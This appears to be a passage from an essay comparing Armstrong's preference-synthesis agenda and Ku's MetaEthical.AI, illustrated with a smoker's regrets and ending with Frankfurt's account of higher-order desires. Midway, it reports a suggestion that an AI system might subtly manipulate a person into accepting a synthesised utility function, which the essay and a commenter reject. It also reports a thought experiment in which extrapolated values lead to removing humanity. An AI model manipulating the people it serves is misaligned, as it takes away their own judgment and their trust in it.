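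The weaker meta-preference would still have an effect if she could cut down rather than only smoke or abstain. Let x be the share of her present cigarettes that she keeps, and suppose her craving is satisfied to the degree √x and her health to the degree √(1−x). Each extra cigarette then does less for her craving than the one before, and each further cigarette given up does less for her health. If the weight of smoking is a, the total a√x + 2√(1−x) is highest at x = a²/(a² + 4). With no meta-preference she would keep about 69% of her cigarettes. She would keep about 59% if the meta-preference multiplied the weight by 0.8, and 36% if it halved the weight. The compromises that Armstrong expects from adding preferences depend on diminishing returns of this kind, because if each cigarette counted the same, the best choice would again be all or nothing.

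Under the agenda, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, but the arithmetic isn't fixed. In *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong adds and subtracts. Each value has a weight and can endorse other values, which raises their weights, or "unendorse" them, which lowers their weights, but never below zero. Subtracting can give a different result from multiplying. Taking 1.5 from the smoker's craving, which has weight 3, is the same as halving it, but a craving with weight 1 would fall to 0.5 if halved and to zero if 1.5 were subtracted.

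The floor at zero matters because disapproving of a desire differs from desiring its opposite. A man who says he isn't worried about his weight is making slimness less important to him, but he doesn't want to be fat. One reader of *Resolving human values completely and adequately* asked why Armstrong needed separate numbers for weight and endorsement. One reason may be that a single number would make the smoker's strong craving, which she disowns, look the same as a weak craving she has no opinion about.

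A commenter on a related essay worried that many people have "seemingly terrible" meta-preferences and that applying them would make the synthesis worse. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give the meta-preferences less weight than the lower-level preferences, and that he was still working on how to handle people who are both ignorant and confident. The designer would then have to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, which is a large exception in a method meant to let people judge themselves.

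### The ordering rule

A meta-preference can be about another meta-preference. The smoker wants a cigarette, wishes she did not want cigarettes, and wishes she were less hard on herself. Armstrong requires an ordering in which each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises the method as sorting preferences by level and aggregating them from the top down.

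The procedure starts with the smoker's wish to be less hard on herself, which is two levels above her desire to smoke and isn't about cigarettes. Suppose this wish weakens her disapproval of cigarettes by 40%. Without the wish, the disapproval would reduce the weight of smoking by 1.5, but now it reduces it by only 0.9. Smoking ends up with a weight of 2.1 against 2 for health, so the cigarette that was a mistake in the second row of the table no longer is.

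The rule prevents loops. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference. If it could increase the weight of all simple preferences by half, including its own, its weight would go from 2 to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75, and keep growing. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so it would lower its own weight.

Armstrong's earlier essay allowed values to refer to one another in circles and dealt with the circles by averaging. Suppose the smoker's strict side has weight 2, her relaxed side has weight 1, and each favors ignoring the other. Each subtracts its weight from the other's. If the strict side goes first, it keeps its 2 and reduces the relaxed side to zero. If the relaxed side goes first, it keeps its 1 and reduces the strict side to 1. Averaging the two orders gives the strict side 1.5 and the relaxed side 0.5. This method always produces an answer, though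 Armstrong admitted that the mathematics held no real insight. Ranking the preferences also guarantees that the calculation finishes, but it doesn't show that the preferences at the top deserve their position.

Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or simple ones to get extra weight. Armstrong first combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to change how the method treats the other preferences. He uses the standard method for this first step even when the meta-preferences contradict it, because the calculation needs a starting point and a fixed one ensures that it reaches an answer. He compares the standard method to a basic first design for a racing car, which an AI system would then be free to improve.

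Armstrong lets these wishes change how preferences are combined but not dictate what the result looks like. For example, a person's wish to give simple preferences extra weight counts, but a wish for the final utility function to be simple does not. He leaves judgments about the result as a whole, such as whether it would be a disaster, out of the calculation, though the designers may use a few of them as a final check. Armstrong warns that designers who do so may be overriding the person with their own opinions. He thinks this may be unavoidable, since most people have never considered how to synthesise their preferences.

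### Sorting preferences into biases and the rest

Armstrong's synthesis uses a person's idea of her own errors most directly when it groups her preferences. He suggests taking some of the labels for this grouping from her meta-preferences. For example, the meta-preference "I would like to be free of bias" contains some model of what a bias is. If she holds this meta-preference strongly, the procedure could sort all her other preferences by whether they are biases according to her own model.

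Suppose the smoker thinks of a bias as a want that she has when she is tired and disowns the next morning. The program learns to recognise such wants and groups her craving after dinner with her urge to shop online at midnight, which she has never commented on. Her meta-preference then lowers the weight of the whole group. The regret rule could not do this because it applied only to choices she had commented on. If a man who smokes gladly has the same craving but his idea of bias doesn't cover it, the craving keeps its full weight.

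The method uses her general idea of bias to judge particular cases, and this can conflict with her own judgment of those cases. If she tends to phone her sister when she is tired, the program may class the wish to phone as a bias, even though she is always glad that she called. Her gladness is also a weighted preference, so it can count against that classification, but Armstrong gives no rule for when a particular judgment should correct the general one. The proposal takes up a few sentences of the agenda, and he does not say how strong the wish to be free of bias must be before the program sorts by it.

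People do not always want to be rid of their unreflective reactions. Armstrong discusses instinctive attitudes that can persist whatever a person believes. Most people fear touching a fire and are content to keep that fear. Someone who fears flying may want to lose that fear. A person on an amusement park ride knows she is safe and does not want to be paralysed by terror, but she also doesn't want the ride to feel perfectly safe and bland. A method that could only keep or delete preferences would leave her with too much fear or none, whereas giving the fear a lower weight can preserve some of it.

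### Wrong facts and bad values

Armstrong intends the synthesis to remove errors of fact. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The AI system records that he wants happiness and respect, and if he is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the system steers him away from it. Similarly, a preference based on the belief that trees can think becomes a preference about what to do if trees could think. The smoker's first cigarette would also count as a mistake, because a false belief led to it.

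Removing a false belief does not always determine which values a person should hold without it. In *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong considers someone who thinks it is fine to eat pigs and wrong to have liposuction, because humans have souls and pigs do not. Without the belief in souls, this person might decide that minds matter and stop eating pigs, or decide that any alteration of the body is fine. He might also keep both of his old rules and call them natural and traditional. Armstrong would have the AI system work out how the person himself would want to resolve this.

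The synthesis does not correct values in this way. Armstrong says that if the person is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will be too. He accepts this because he distrusts the alternative, in which a person keeps refining her values until they are consistent with her view of what they should be. Very simple values pass that test easily, so the process may discard most of what she cares about. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each new version extends its compassion further, first to insects and then to rocks, until one removes humanity to protect the mountains, and every step looks like an improvement to the version taking it. Armstrong therefore ties the result to the person's current preferences, although he would let her include those she can reasonably expect to have in the future.

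Armstrong lists two problems that he cannot solve. The first comes from preferences that refer to themselves, which the ordering rule excludes instead of resolving. He thinks that logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved, could handle the purely formal paradoxes. He worries more about how people will react. Most people resent being told what they really want, and he expects them to reject or want to change any synthesis that a machine presents to them. This reaction acts like a preference against every possible output of the procedure. The smoker may say every morning that the last cigarette was a mistake and still object when an assistant tells her so.

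*Resolving human values completely and adequately* suggests that designers might as well ignore a person's objections if she would object equally to every verdict, but that they can try to reduce her objections if she would object to some verdicts more than others. It proposes involving her in building the utility function so that she is more likely to accept it. It also suggests that if the designers were confident that the function was safe, they might want the AI system to manipulate her subtly towards it. A commenter asked why the system should not simply let her rebel at times and change the function if she thought she wanted that, since she would trust the system less if she discovered the manipulation. The commenter seems right, because a person who has been manipulated into accepting a verdict on her choices has not judged them herself.

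The second problem is that people want to keep improving morally, but a synthesis would stabilise their values. Armstrong can reproduce only some of what people mean by moral growth, such as learning new facts about what makes humanity flourish. He says that even his own idea of moral growth includes more than that.

### Nothing to check the result against

Armstrong wrote in the agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to turn partial preferences into general ones. A commenter did not see how. He said he valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. People try to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and he thought an AI system might have to learn to do the same. Armstrong replied that the difficulty arose in the earlier step of working out what a person's concepts refer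 to, and agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

Moving the problem to an earlier step does not make it easier. In the interview, Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and says that only the underdefinition is really hard to deal with. He imagines a race of people bred to want slavery, who want it very strongly but do not enjoy it. Most people's objections to slavery assume that slaves are both coerced and unhappy, but these slaves would be willing and still not enjoy it. Someone who had never considered this case would have no partial preference about it, so there would be nothing to extend. Armstrong recommends avoiding futures in which our moral categories break down like this. The smoker's ordinary evenings do not raise this difficulty, because she has thought about cigarettes for twenty years.

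Armstrong had said that the regret rule helps to define a person's values, and another commenter argued that the same is true of the whole synthesis. The commenter reasoned that a human being is a cluster of atoms, and that preferences appear only when someone describes that cluster at a certain level of detail. The AI system therefore has no "actual preferences" to check itself against, and the most it can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

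This rules out the most natural way of testing the method, which is to compare its results with the correct ones, as one would with an image classifier. Armstrong writes, "There is no ideal outcome to compare with." He relies on robustness instead. Suppose a person is torn between maximising the total happiness in the world and maximising the average. A powerful AI system that weighted the two aims equally would create a very different future from one that weighted them 45 to 55. Armstrong expects that the person would find both futures about equally good, provided the system also took account of everything else she cared about. If a small change in the procedure could turn a good result into a disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had failed.

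The smoker example supports Armstrong's view of the quality of the result. Abstaining scores 2. If her meta-preference multiplies the weight of smoking by 0.66, smoking scores 1.98 and loses, but if it multiplies the weight by 0.67, smoking scores 2.01 and wins. An assistant that used the wrong figure would leave her at most 0.02 worse off. But the same small difference decides whether last night's cigarette counts as a mistake or a sensible choice, and nobody can measure the strength of a wish to two decimal places. A procedure may therefore be reliable enough to guide an assistant but not to identify, in close cases, which of a person's past choices were errors.

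### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong called the agenda version 0.9, a prerelease. He gave it a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods. When a reader asked for open problems, he pointed to a toy model of preference learning and said the ideas needed to work better and more generally.

By 2022 Armstrong was working at a company called Aligned AI on one part of the problem, how to extend concepts to new situations. He explains the work in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety podcast. In one of his examples, a program gets a reward for images of smiling people, each image with the word "happy" written on it. Later it encounters images in which the faces and the words do not match. The program then has to detect that its original goal could have referred to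 either the faces or the words, and produce both versions as candidates. Armstrong says people have often managed this kind of extension, as when the principle that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women.

The company began with images because they were easy to experiment on, so its results do not show whether a machine could extend a person's values. They are relevant to the objection about machine learning, since Armstrong reports that relatively standard training methods can generate the alternative interpretations. He considers generating them more important than choosing between them, because most of the difficulty is in producing the right interpretation in the first place. He sees asking a human to choose as only a stopgap.

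By the time of his AXRP interview, Armstrong had also become less definite about the order of the steps. The agenda starts with the highest meta-preferences, but in the interview he says that one could instead extend a person's ordinary values first and then try to fit them to her meta-preferences, and that nobody yet knows which order would work better.

Armstrong still gave meta-preferences a role in ruling out absurd extensions that fit all the evidence. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how a machine could avoid deciding, for example, that he wants a large bank balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a small one after that. Armstrong referred him back to the agenda. If asked whether they would like their values to reverse for a reason like that, people would say no, and the machine could use this answer to reject the extension. He added that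 this step also needs an assumption linking what people say to what they value.

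## How MetaEthical.AI extrapolates values from a person's own standards

Armstrong's synthesis combines the preferences a person already has. June Ku's proposal, MetaEthical.AI, instead works out which values the person would reach if they decided better by their own standards, and makes those values the AI system's goal. Ku released it in 2019 as a program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. Late that year, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, an outline for a discussion group, gave a more readable version. In 2021 Ku gave a talk on the project and took questions from Armstrong.

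### A complete causal model of the brain

The definition starts from mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The outline uses causal models as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them. These specify how each variable depends on the others, so they give the result of intervening to change a variable as well as what happens without intervention. A causal model of the smoker's brain would give the next state for every possible state and input, including inputs from dinners she will never attend.

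Ku assumes such a model, which nobody has, along with unlimited computing power. An oracle might supply the model, or whole brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular brains, might serve instead. One reader expected the code to contain steps that nobody knows how to compute, but Ku could name only one, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, and suggested replacing it with a finite approximation. The rest should be computable, though perhaps in "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test at that point, mostly the easier ones. Ku expected minor bugs in the others, but no one can run the whole program to check.

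Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the smoker would do, but not how she comes to do it. Ku's observer also knows the process that produces a person's actions, so he could distinguish a poker player who calls to win money from one who calls to flatter an opponent. But he starts with a list of physical states, none of which is labeled as a belief, a desire or a mistake.

### Choosing the decision algorithm

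To find beliefs and desires, the observer looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. A function f translates each brain state into a state of this algorithm. The rule T takes the brain from one state to the next, and the rule D does the same for the algorithm. The outline requires that running the brain from a state b and then translating always gives the same result as translating b first and then running the algorithm, so f(T(b)) = D(f(b)).

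Suppose a translation maps two of the smoker's brain states to the same state of mind, "wants a cigarette and has one to hand". She lights the cigarette after one and puts it back after the other. A deterministic algorithm cannot match both, because it reaches only one decision from a given state of mind. The translation needs a further distinction, perhaps that in the second case she believes her sister is about to arrive. Ku takes this part of the theory from David Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation. The theory also draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

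This test is too easy to pass by itself. A translation that gave every brain state its own decision state, and copied the transitions, would satisfy it and explain nothing. The outline therefore looks for the algorithm that best meets several further requirements:

- Compression: the algorithm should describe the brain's transitions far more briefly than a list of them would. A few beliefs and desires that account for thousands of the smoker's evenings do this, and a separate rule for each evening does not.
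- Probabilistic coherence: her credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models she holds. If she is sure that smoking always makes her cough, and sure that she will smoke, she should be sure that she will cough.
- Instrumental rationality: her decisions should serve the utility functions that the algorithm attributes to her.
- Ambition: the algorithm should explain as much as possible. An account that covered her blinking perfectly and ignored her choices would do badly.

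The observer must also work out what the smoker's thoughts are about. A commenter on the 2021 talk argued that an observer cannot tell this from a brain alone, just as someone looking at the spring in a thermostat cannot tell whether the thermostat's goal is to heat or to cool without seeing what the switch controls. In Ku's view, the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and a person's thoughts refer to outside things when that interpretation better explains her brain and behaviour. Suppose the smoker wants healthy lungs, worries about damage she cannot feel and books a scan to look for it. Her behaviour makes more sense if her wish is about her lungs than if it is only about her sensations, which a drug that stopped her feeling breathless would satisfy.

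### Decisions about what to value

A first-order utility function scores outcomes and guides decisions about what to do. People also decide what to value and how to decide, and Ku calls the criteria for these decisions a higher-order utility function. Suppose the observer finds that the smoker's brain uses the criterion that a want deserves weight only if she still approves of it the next morning. Discounting her craving then scores higher than keeping it at full strength, because she never approves of it by then. In Ku's terms, discounting it is the optimal decision, even if she never makes it.

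Ku tells the AI system how to find these criteria but takes no official position on what they are in humans. Unofficially, Ku suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgments of particular cases until they agree.

A person need not be able to state her standards. According to Ku, conscious desires and first-order views matter little unless they are "endorsed by the standards we implicitly appeal to when reflecting". Self-judgments therefore matter less here than they did under the regret rule. If the smoker says "I shouldn't have lit that" only because a doctor frightened her, and by her own standards the fright shouldn't count, then her regret is sincere but mistaken. She may also have made mistakes that she has never regretted.

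The outline calls the values that result from better decisions a person's rational utility function. Her decision algorithm would reach this function if it made "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". An observer could use it to judge her past choices by checking whether another option open to her would have scored higher.

### Weighing simulated futures

The direct way to find this function would be to read the criteria from the brain and apply them. Ku tried that first but gave up because the brain is too messy. For example, the smoker may apply her morning-after test to cigarettes but forget it when she shops online, in which case no single statement of the criterion would be accurate.

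The final specification instead has the AI system simulate all of a person's possible continuations, meaning the ways her mind could develop from its present state. The system then combines their utility functions using a social welfare function, a rule from economics that turns several individuals' preferences into one. Ku calls this a parliamentary procedure. Its members are later versions of the same person, and three weights determine how much each one counts.

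*Optimality of prescriptions* is how well a continuation's decisions about what to value satisfy the person's own higher-order criteria. *Agential identity* is the extent to which the continuation is still the same agent, which Ku compares to personal identity. A simulated mind can drift far from its starting point, and this weight is meant to make the result reflect the person's own dispositions and not "that of a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion". *Likelihood* is how probable the continuation is. Without it, a future that depends on a long series of unlikely accidents would count as much as an ordinary one.

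Suppose the smoker has only three continuations. In one, she spends a quiet month thinking about how she wants to live. In another, she copies a friend who smokes. In the last, a drug leaves her able to reason well by her own standards but makes her indifferent to her family. As an illustration, the table multiplies the three weights. The numbers are invented, and Ku does not say in the posts that the weights multiply.

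| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm reflection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Imitating a friend | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 19% |
| Drug-altered mind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 2% |

The drug-altered mind scores as well on optimality as the calm one. Without the weight for agential identity, the drug-altered mind's share would rise from 2% to 14%.

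A drawback of weighting continuations by likelihood is that what a person would value on her own best standards can depend on how much free time she is likely to have. Suppose the smoker takes a second job, so that the chance of a quiet month falls to 0.1 and the chance that she copies her friend rises to 0.8. Her standards haven't changed, and each continuation serves them as well as before, but calm reflection now has only 29% of the weight and imitation has 67%. A designer could give likelihood less influence, but improbable continuations would then count for more.

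The continuations' utility functions must still be combined into one. The outline used ordinal utility functions, which rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. A commenter pointed out that such a ranking cannot settle choices that involve risk. If the combined function ranks quitting above cutting down, and cutting down above carrying on, an assistant still would not know whether to choose a plan that is sure to make the smoker cut down or one with an even chance of making her quit and an even chance of changing nothing. Ku accepted the point and proposed ranking lotteries, gambles with stated probabilities, instead of simple outcomes.

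The commenter also noticed that the compromise depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the designer splits "carrying on" into smoking in the kitchen and smoking in the garden, which all the continuations rank equally. After the split, a continuation that ranks smoking above quitting differs from the others on two pairs of outcomes instead of one, so the compromise may change. Ku answered that the first version takes the division as given, from an oracle or from the AI system's own model of the world.

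The same kind of rule then combines different people's rational utility functions into a goal for the AI system. The outline first translates each function from the person's own concepts into the things in the world those concepts refer to, so that the rule can compare the functions.

### What counts as a distortion

Agential identity is the absence of distortion, so the weight is only as clear as the definition of distortion. Ku defines a distortion as a change in a person's values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects this definition to cover noise, biases and mere associations, but it does not list them.

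Two changes caused by chemicals can therefore be classified differently. If the smoker gets drunk and stops caring about her health, that is a distortion. If she decides by her own criteria to weaken her craving and takes a medicine that does so, the change is not a distortion, because her criteria govern it.

A commenter asked how Ku could distinguish bias from taste, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku added little to the definition in reply, but under the definition the answer depends on the person. Suppose the smoker and a colleague both come to love jazz after a year of hearing it in the office. Her standards are to stay open to unfamiliar music and keep what rewards attention, and her taste grew by following them. The colleague likes jazz only because he associates it with a pleasant office, so the change is a distortion only in him. The objection still applies to the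 criteria themselves, since any criterion might be another bias. Ku replied that anyone who asks whether a criterion is rational has to appeal to another higher-order criterion, unless the criterion can judge itself, which raises the question of its authority.

The commenter also found the approach strange, because much of what makes people unique seems to lie in their distortions, and without them everyone might end up with the same values. Ku does not believe in norms that hold for all agents, and expects human standards to largely overlap, because of our shared evolution, but to differ in subtle ways. Even a shared standard could require each person to take account of her present state, and so lead to different values. The definition also protects individuality in a way Ku did not mention. It counts only changes as distortions, so the smoker's fondness for her home town is not one, however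 she came by it. But if she moved and grew fond of another town just by living there, that would count against the continuation, although most people would consider it an ordinary part of life.

Ku introduced the concept of distortion because a simulation has to place the brain in particular circumstances, which bring influences of their own. The concept does not cover everything that can go wrong in a person's thinking. It also excludes a criterion that other criteria overrule, which Ku compares to a reason that had some weight but was outweighed.

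The two weights measure different failings. A continuation in which the smoker's values never change has perfect agential identity, but it satisfies her criteria badly if they call for change. If she instead reflects well and then a bereavement makes her bitter, the continuation does well on optimality but loses agential identity.

### Status games and simulated people

A commenter on the 2021 talk doubted that people's fundamental norms determine much, because their moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they play. The commenter said that many of these games make people want to keep further reflection from changing their views, and asked what the algorithm would do with such people.

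Ku agreed that people's moral views do not follow closely from correct reasoning, but did not see this as a problem for the theory. People's views come partly from reasoning from their norms and partly from status. The procedure avoids the influence of status and follows the paths on which the person reasons correctly. Suppose the smoker's workmates regard quitting as snobbery, and she refuses to think about it because she wants to keep their respect. If, by her own criteria, keeping their respect is not a good reason to avoid the question, her refusal is a distortion, and the procedure gives more weight to the continuations in which she does think about quitting.

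This works when the wish to freeze comes from outside the person's criteria. If one of the criteria is "do not reopen settled questions", a continuation that follows it scores well, unless her other criteria overrule it. Ku's reply also doesn't answer the first half of the question. If a person's norms allow several conclusions, correct reasoning can end in any of them. In the illustration, the conclusion she is most likely to reach gets the most weight, and her surroundings largely determine which one she is most likely to reach, so the status game would still affect the result.

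The same commenter asked how the design compared with an earlier one by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano's design is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers describe a process for finding the right goal instead of writing the goal down. In his version, the AI system works out what people would conclude after very long deliberation. Christiano (2012) wrote in *A formalization of indirect normativity* that he did not consider this an adequate solution, but that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. The commenter liked that Christiano's design takes no position on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and distrusted Ku's stronger assumptions.

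Ku objects that Christiano's proposal simulates the entire person, biases included. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in unprecedented circumstances or develop values that no longer reflect those of the original people. Safeguards could reduce these dangers, but Ku compares them to epicycles, extra parts that correct for poor input. Ku would rather understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that alone.

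That is a fair description of Ku's first plan, but the final specification also simulates the whole mind, because Ku could not separate the criteria from the rest of the brain. The remaining difference is the weighting. In Christiano's proposal, people deliberate and the AI system adopts their conclusion, whereas Ku's procedure scores each continuation by the person's own standards and discounts continuations that have changed for other reasons. This is an improvement if the weights are right, but if the AI system misreads the person's criteria, it will score every continuation against the wrong standard.

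Responding to the objection that the metaethics might be wrong, Ku conceded that a design built on one theory may be brittle. Ku proposes that people check whether their concept of "ought" matches the theory programmed into the AI, and ideally program in a theory that would correct itself over time. Ku would also make the system show its work and solve unrelated philosophical problems as a test, though someone would still have to judge the answers.

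### Extrapolation and synthesis

Ku's view resembles one that AI alignment researchers call extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines it as the idea that a question about what is right concerns the result of extrapolating our present way of making decisions, in directions such as knowing more, having time to consider more arguments and having more self-control. In Ku's view, the person's own criteria determine the direction. If the smoker's criteria don't value self-control, a continuation of the smoker isn't rated higher for having more of it.

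Armstrong refuses to extrapolate in this way, and the two proposals differ on most of what follows.

| Question | Armstrong's synthesis | MetaEthical.AI |
|---|---|---|
| What does it start from? | Partial preferences in a person's mental models | A complete causal model of her brain |
| What do her higher-order standards do? | Raise or lower the weights of other preferences | Decide which continuations count for most |
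| How much does a felt regret count? | As much as its strength gives it | Little, unless her standards endorse it |
| Can her values change? | Mostly no, apart from corrected facts and changes she can expect | Yes, where her criteria govern the change |
| Is there a correct answer to approximate? | No | Yes |

Armstrong's synthesis and Ku's proposal can give different verdicts on the smoker's cigarette. Under Armstrong's synthesis, her weak wish not to want cigarettes reduced the weight of her craving by a fifth, and smoking remained the better choice. Under Ku's proposal, the cigarette was a mistake if the smoker's own criteria give no weight to a want she disowns every morning, however weak her wish to be rid of that want.

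Ku wants this freedom to depart from what people now feel because, in Ku's view, present values are not good enough. In hindsight, Ku argues, even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws, and aligning a superintelligent system will take superhuman performance on ethics. Armstrong's synthesis would preserve a bigot's bigotry, whereas Ku's would remove it if it came from status or habit and the bigot's own standards condemned it. The result might surprise the bigot, though, and Armstrong already expects people to reject a machine's account of what they want.

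Armstrong objected to extrapolation with the example of a man who becomes a little more compassionate at each step and ends by removing humanity to protect the mountains. Agential identity would not prevent this, because the man's own criteria govern every change, so no distortion occurs by Ku's definition. Optimality might prevent it, depending on which version of the man supplies the criteria. Ku writes of continuations that satisfy "the agent's own higher-order decision criteria", which suggests the man's current standards, and those would presumably condemn his final version. But higher-order decisions include decisions about how to decide, so the criteria can change along the way. If each version's revised criteria judged the next step, every step would satisfy them and he would still end by removing humanity.

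### Charity as a normative assumption

Ku's proposal also needs a normative assumption early on, in choosing the decision algorithm. In the philosophy of language, the principle of charity is to interpret people as mostly reasonable. Ku applies it to speech in a discussion of consciousness, arguing that an interpreter who could read someone as often speaking the truth would need a compelling reason to read him as nearly always wrong. The proposal's requirements of coherence and instrumental rationality apply the same principle to a whole brain.

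Without them, a complete causal model would not settle the question that behaviour left open. The two routes from a brain state to a decision still agree under Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which the smoker's wants and aversions are swapped and the algorithm pursues whatever it is averse to. The compression requirement barely counts against this interpretation. The observer rejects it because it makes her instrumentally irrational, but nothing in her brain shows that she isn't.

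Taken to its limit, charity brings back the perfectly rational smoker who never makes a mistake. Ku's other requirements work against this. A utility function that merely listed her actions would compress badly, and an ambitious algorithm would also have to explain her regret and broken resolutions, though it could explain them as things she likes doing. The number of errors the observer finds therefore depends on how heavily instrumental rationality is weighted against compression and ambition. If it has no weight, the mirror image survives, and if it outweighs everything else, her mistakes disappear.

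A commenter on the talk pointed out that someone with perfect knowledge of a brain could predict every movement from physics, without referring to beliefs or desires. He asked for whom, then, attributing beliefs and desires gives a "better explanation". He would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards for when a system has beliefs and desires. This resembles the view Armstrong accepted, that preferences exist only in someone's description of a person.

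On Ku's account, a physical state is a desire when it plays the right role in the brain, and the desire is as real as the state. In practice an AI system would guess at people's values from ordinary data, but Ku thinks it needs an accurate concept of what its guesses approximate. Unlike Armstrong's account, Ku's therefore has a correct answer that a method can fail to find. But that answer depends on how the requirements on the decision algorithm specify the right role. If a designer gave interpretive charity a different weight, a smoker could have different desires and a different number of mistakes, with no change in her brain.

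## What gives a higher-order judgment its authority

In both Armstrong's synthesis and Ku's proposal, the smoker's wish not to want cigarettes can count against her craving, but not the reverse. This asymmetry needs a justification, because both desires are hers and the craving is often stronger. Philosophers have looked for one since the 1970s, mostly in work on free will.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

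The debate begins with Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do or not do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that a person actually acts on.

Some second-order desires reveal little about how a person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and he may put it out of his own reach before the craving starts. A procedure that gave more weight to every desire a person wished to have would wrongly supply him with the drug. Frankfurt distinguishes such desires from second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves the person to act. He thinks having these volitions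 is essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a wanton.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The last column of the table applies his account to mistakes, which he does not discuss.

| Addict | Which desire he wants to win | Is taking the drug a mistake by his own standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to abstain | Yes |
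| Wanton | He does not care | He has no standard for this |
| Willing | The craving | No |

The wanton addict may be clever enough to deliberate about how to get the drug, and he could regret paying too much for it, but he has no opinion on whether the craving ought to move him. The unwilling addict thinks it ought not to. According to Frankfurt, he identifies with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire more truly his own, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will.

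If Frankfurt is right, the smoker's wish has a special position because it shows which of her desires she sides with. He does not claim that she sides with the better one, and he notes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without any moral purpose, and may deceive herself about them as easily as about her cravings.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. He argues that these are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". The smoker might not care whether her wish to be rid of the craving wins, or might even resent the wish as a remnant of a strict upbringing. If the craving needs her approval before it counts as hers, the wish seems to need it too. A third-order desire could provide that approval, but it would need the support of a fourth-order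 desire.

Part of the trouble is that "higher" has both a descriptive sense and a normative one, as Peeters (2016) points out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. A desire can be higher than another because it is about the other desire, or because it has more authority. Frankfurt's account establishes only that the smoker's wish is about her craving, which does not by itself give the wish more authority.

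Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent someone from forming desires of ever higher orders. In a real person the series is therefore short, and the smoker's ends with a wish about which she has no further wish. Watson objects that she may only have stopped thinking at that point. Anyone who gives her last wish authority has to show that there was a good reason to stop there.

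### Stopping by decision

Frankfurt's original answer was that the authority comes from a person's decisive commitment. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has no reason to ask whether he also wants to want that, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that this is arbitrary because it only forbids going to a higher order. The philosopher Adrian Piper adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains open. If the smoker has weak reasons for rejecting her craving, rejecting it firmly does not make them stronger.

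In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure." He defended it with an analogy from arithmetic, which Peeters sets out. Someone who adds up a column of figures can always check the total again, but if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one, he can stop without being arbitrary. In the same way, a person may stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none, and her decision then makes the desire fully her own.

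The analogy explains why stopping can be reasonable, but it may not hold for desires. The column has a correct total whether or not anyone adds it up, so each check is evidence about that total. If nothing independent of the smoker's own judgment makes a desire the right one to have, repeated checks show only that she agrees with herself.

Decisiveness may also be a bad sign. David Velleman, whose criticism Peeters reports, compares Frankfurt's account with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the patient fell ill because he acknowledged only the love and tried to separate himself from the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends to anyone with conflicting desires. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who identifies with one desire can remain fully aware of the other.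 The reply is fair, but someone who has only a record of firm rejections could not tell whether the person had repressed a desire or rejected it while still aware of it.

By 1992 Frankfurt had moved to a weaker condition, which he called satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when nothing in her tends towards changing her condition. This requires no further desire or decision, so it starts no regress. But exhaustion, resignation and sedatives can also remove any tendency to change. An assistant that took satisfaction to give a desire its authority would have the same reason to pacify the smoker as Armstrong's regret-minimiser had. Scanlon reads Frankfurt's later work as moving from the question of which desires are a person's own to an ideal of psychic health. A psychically healthy person can still wholeheartedly want something bad.

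### Values as a separate source of motivation
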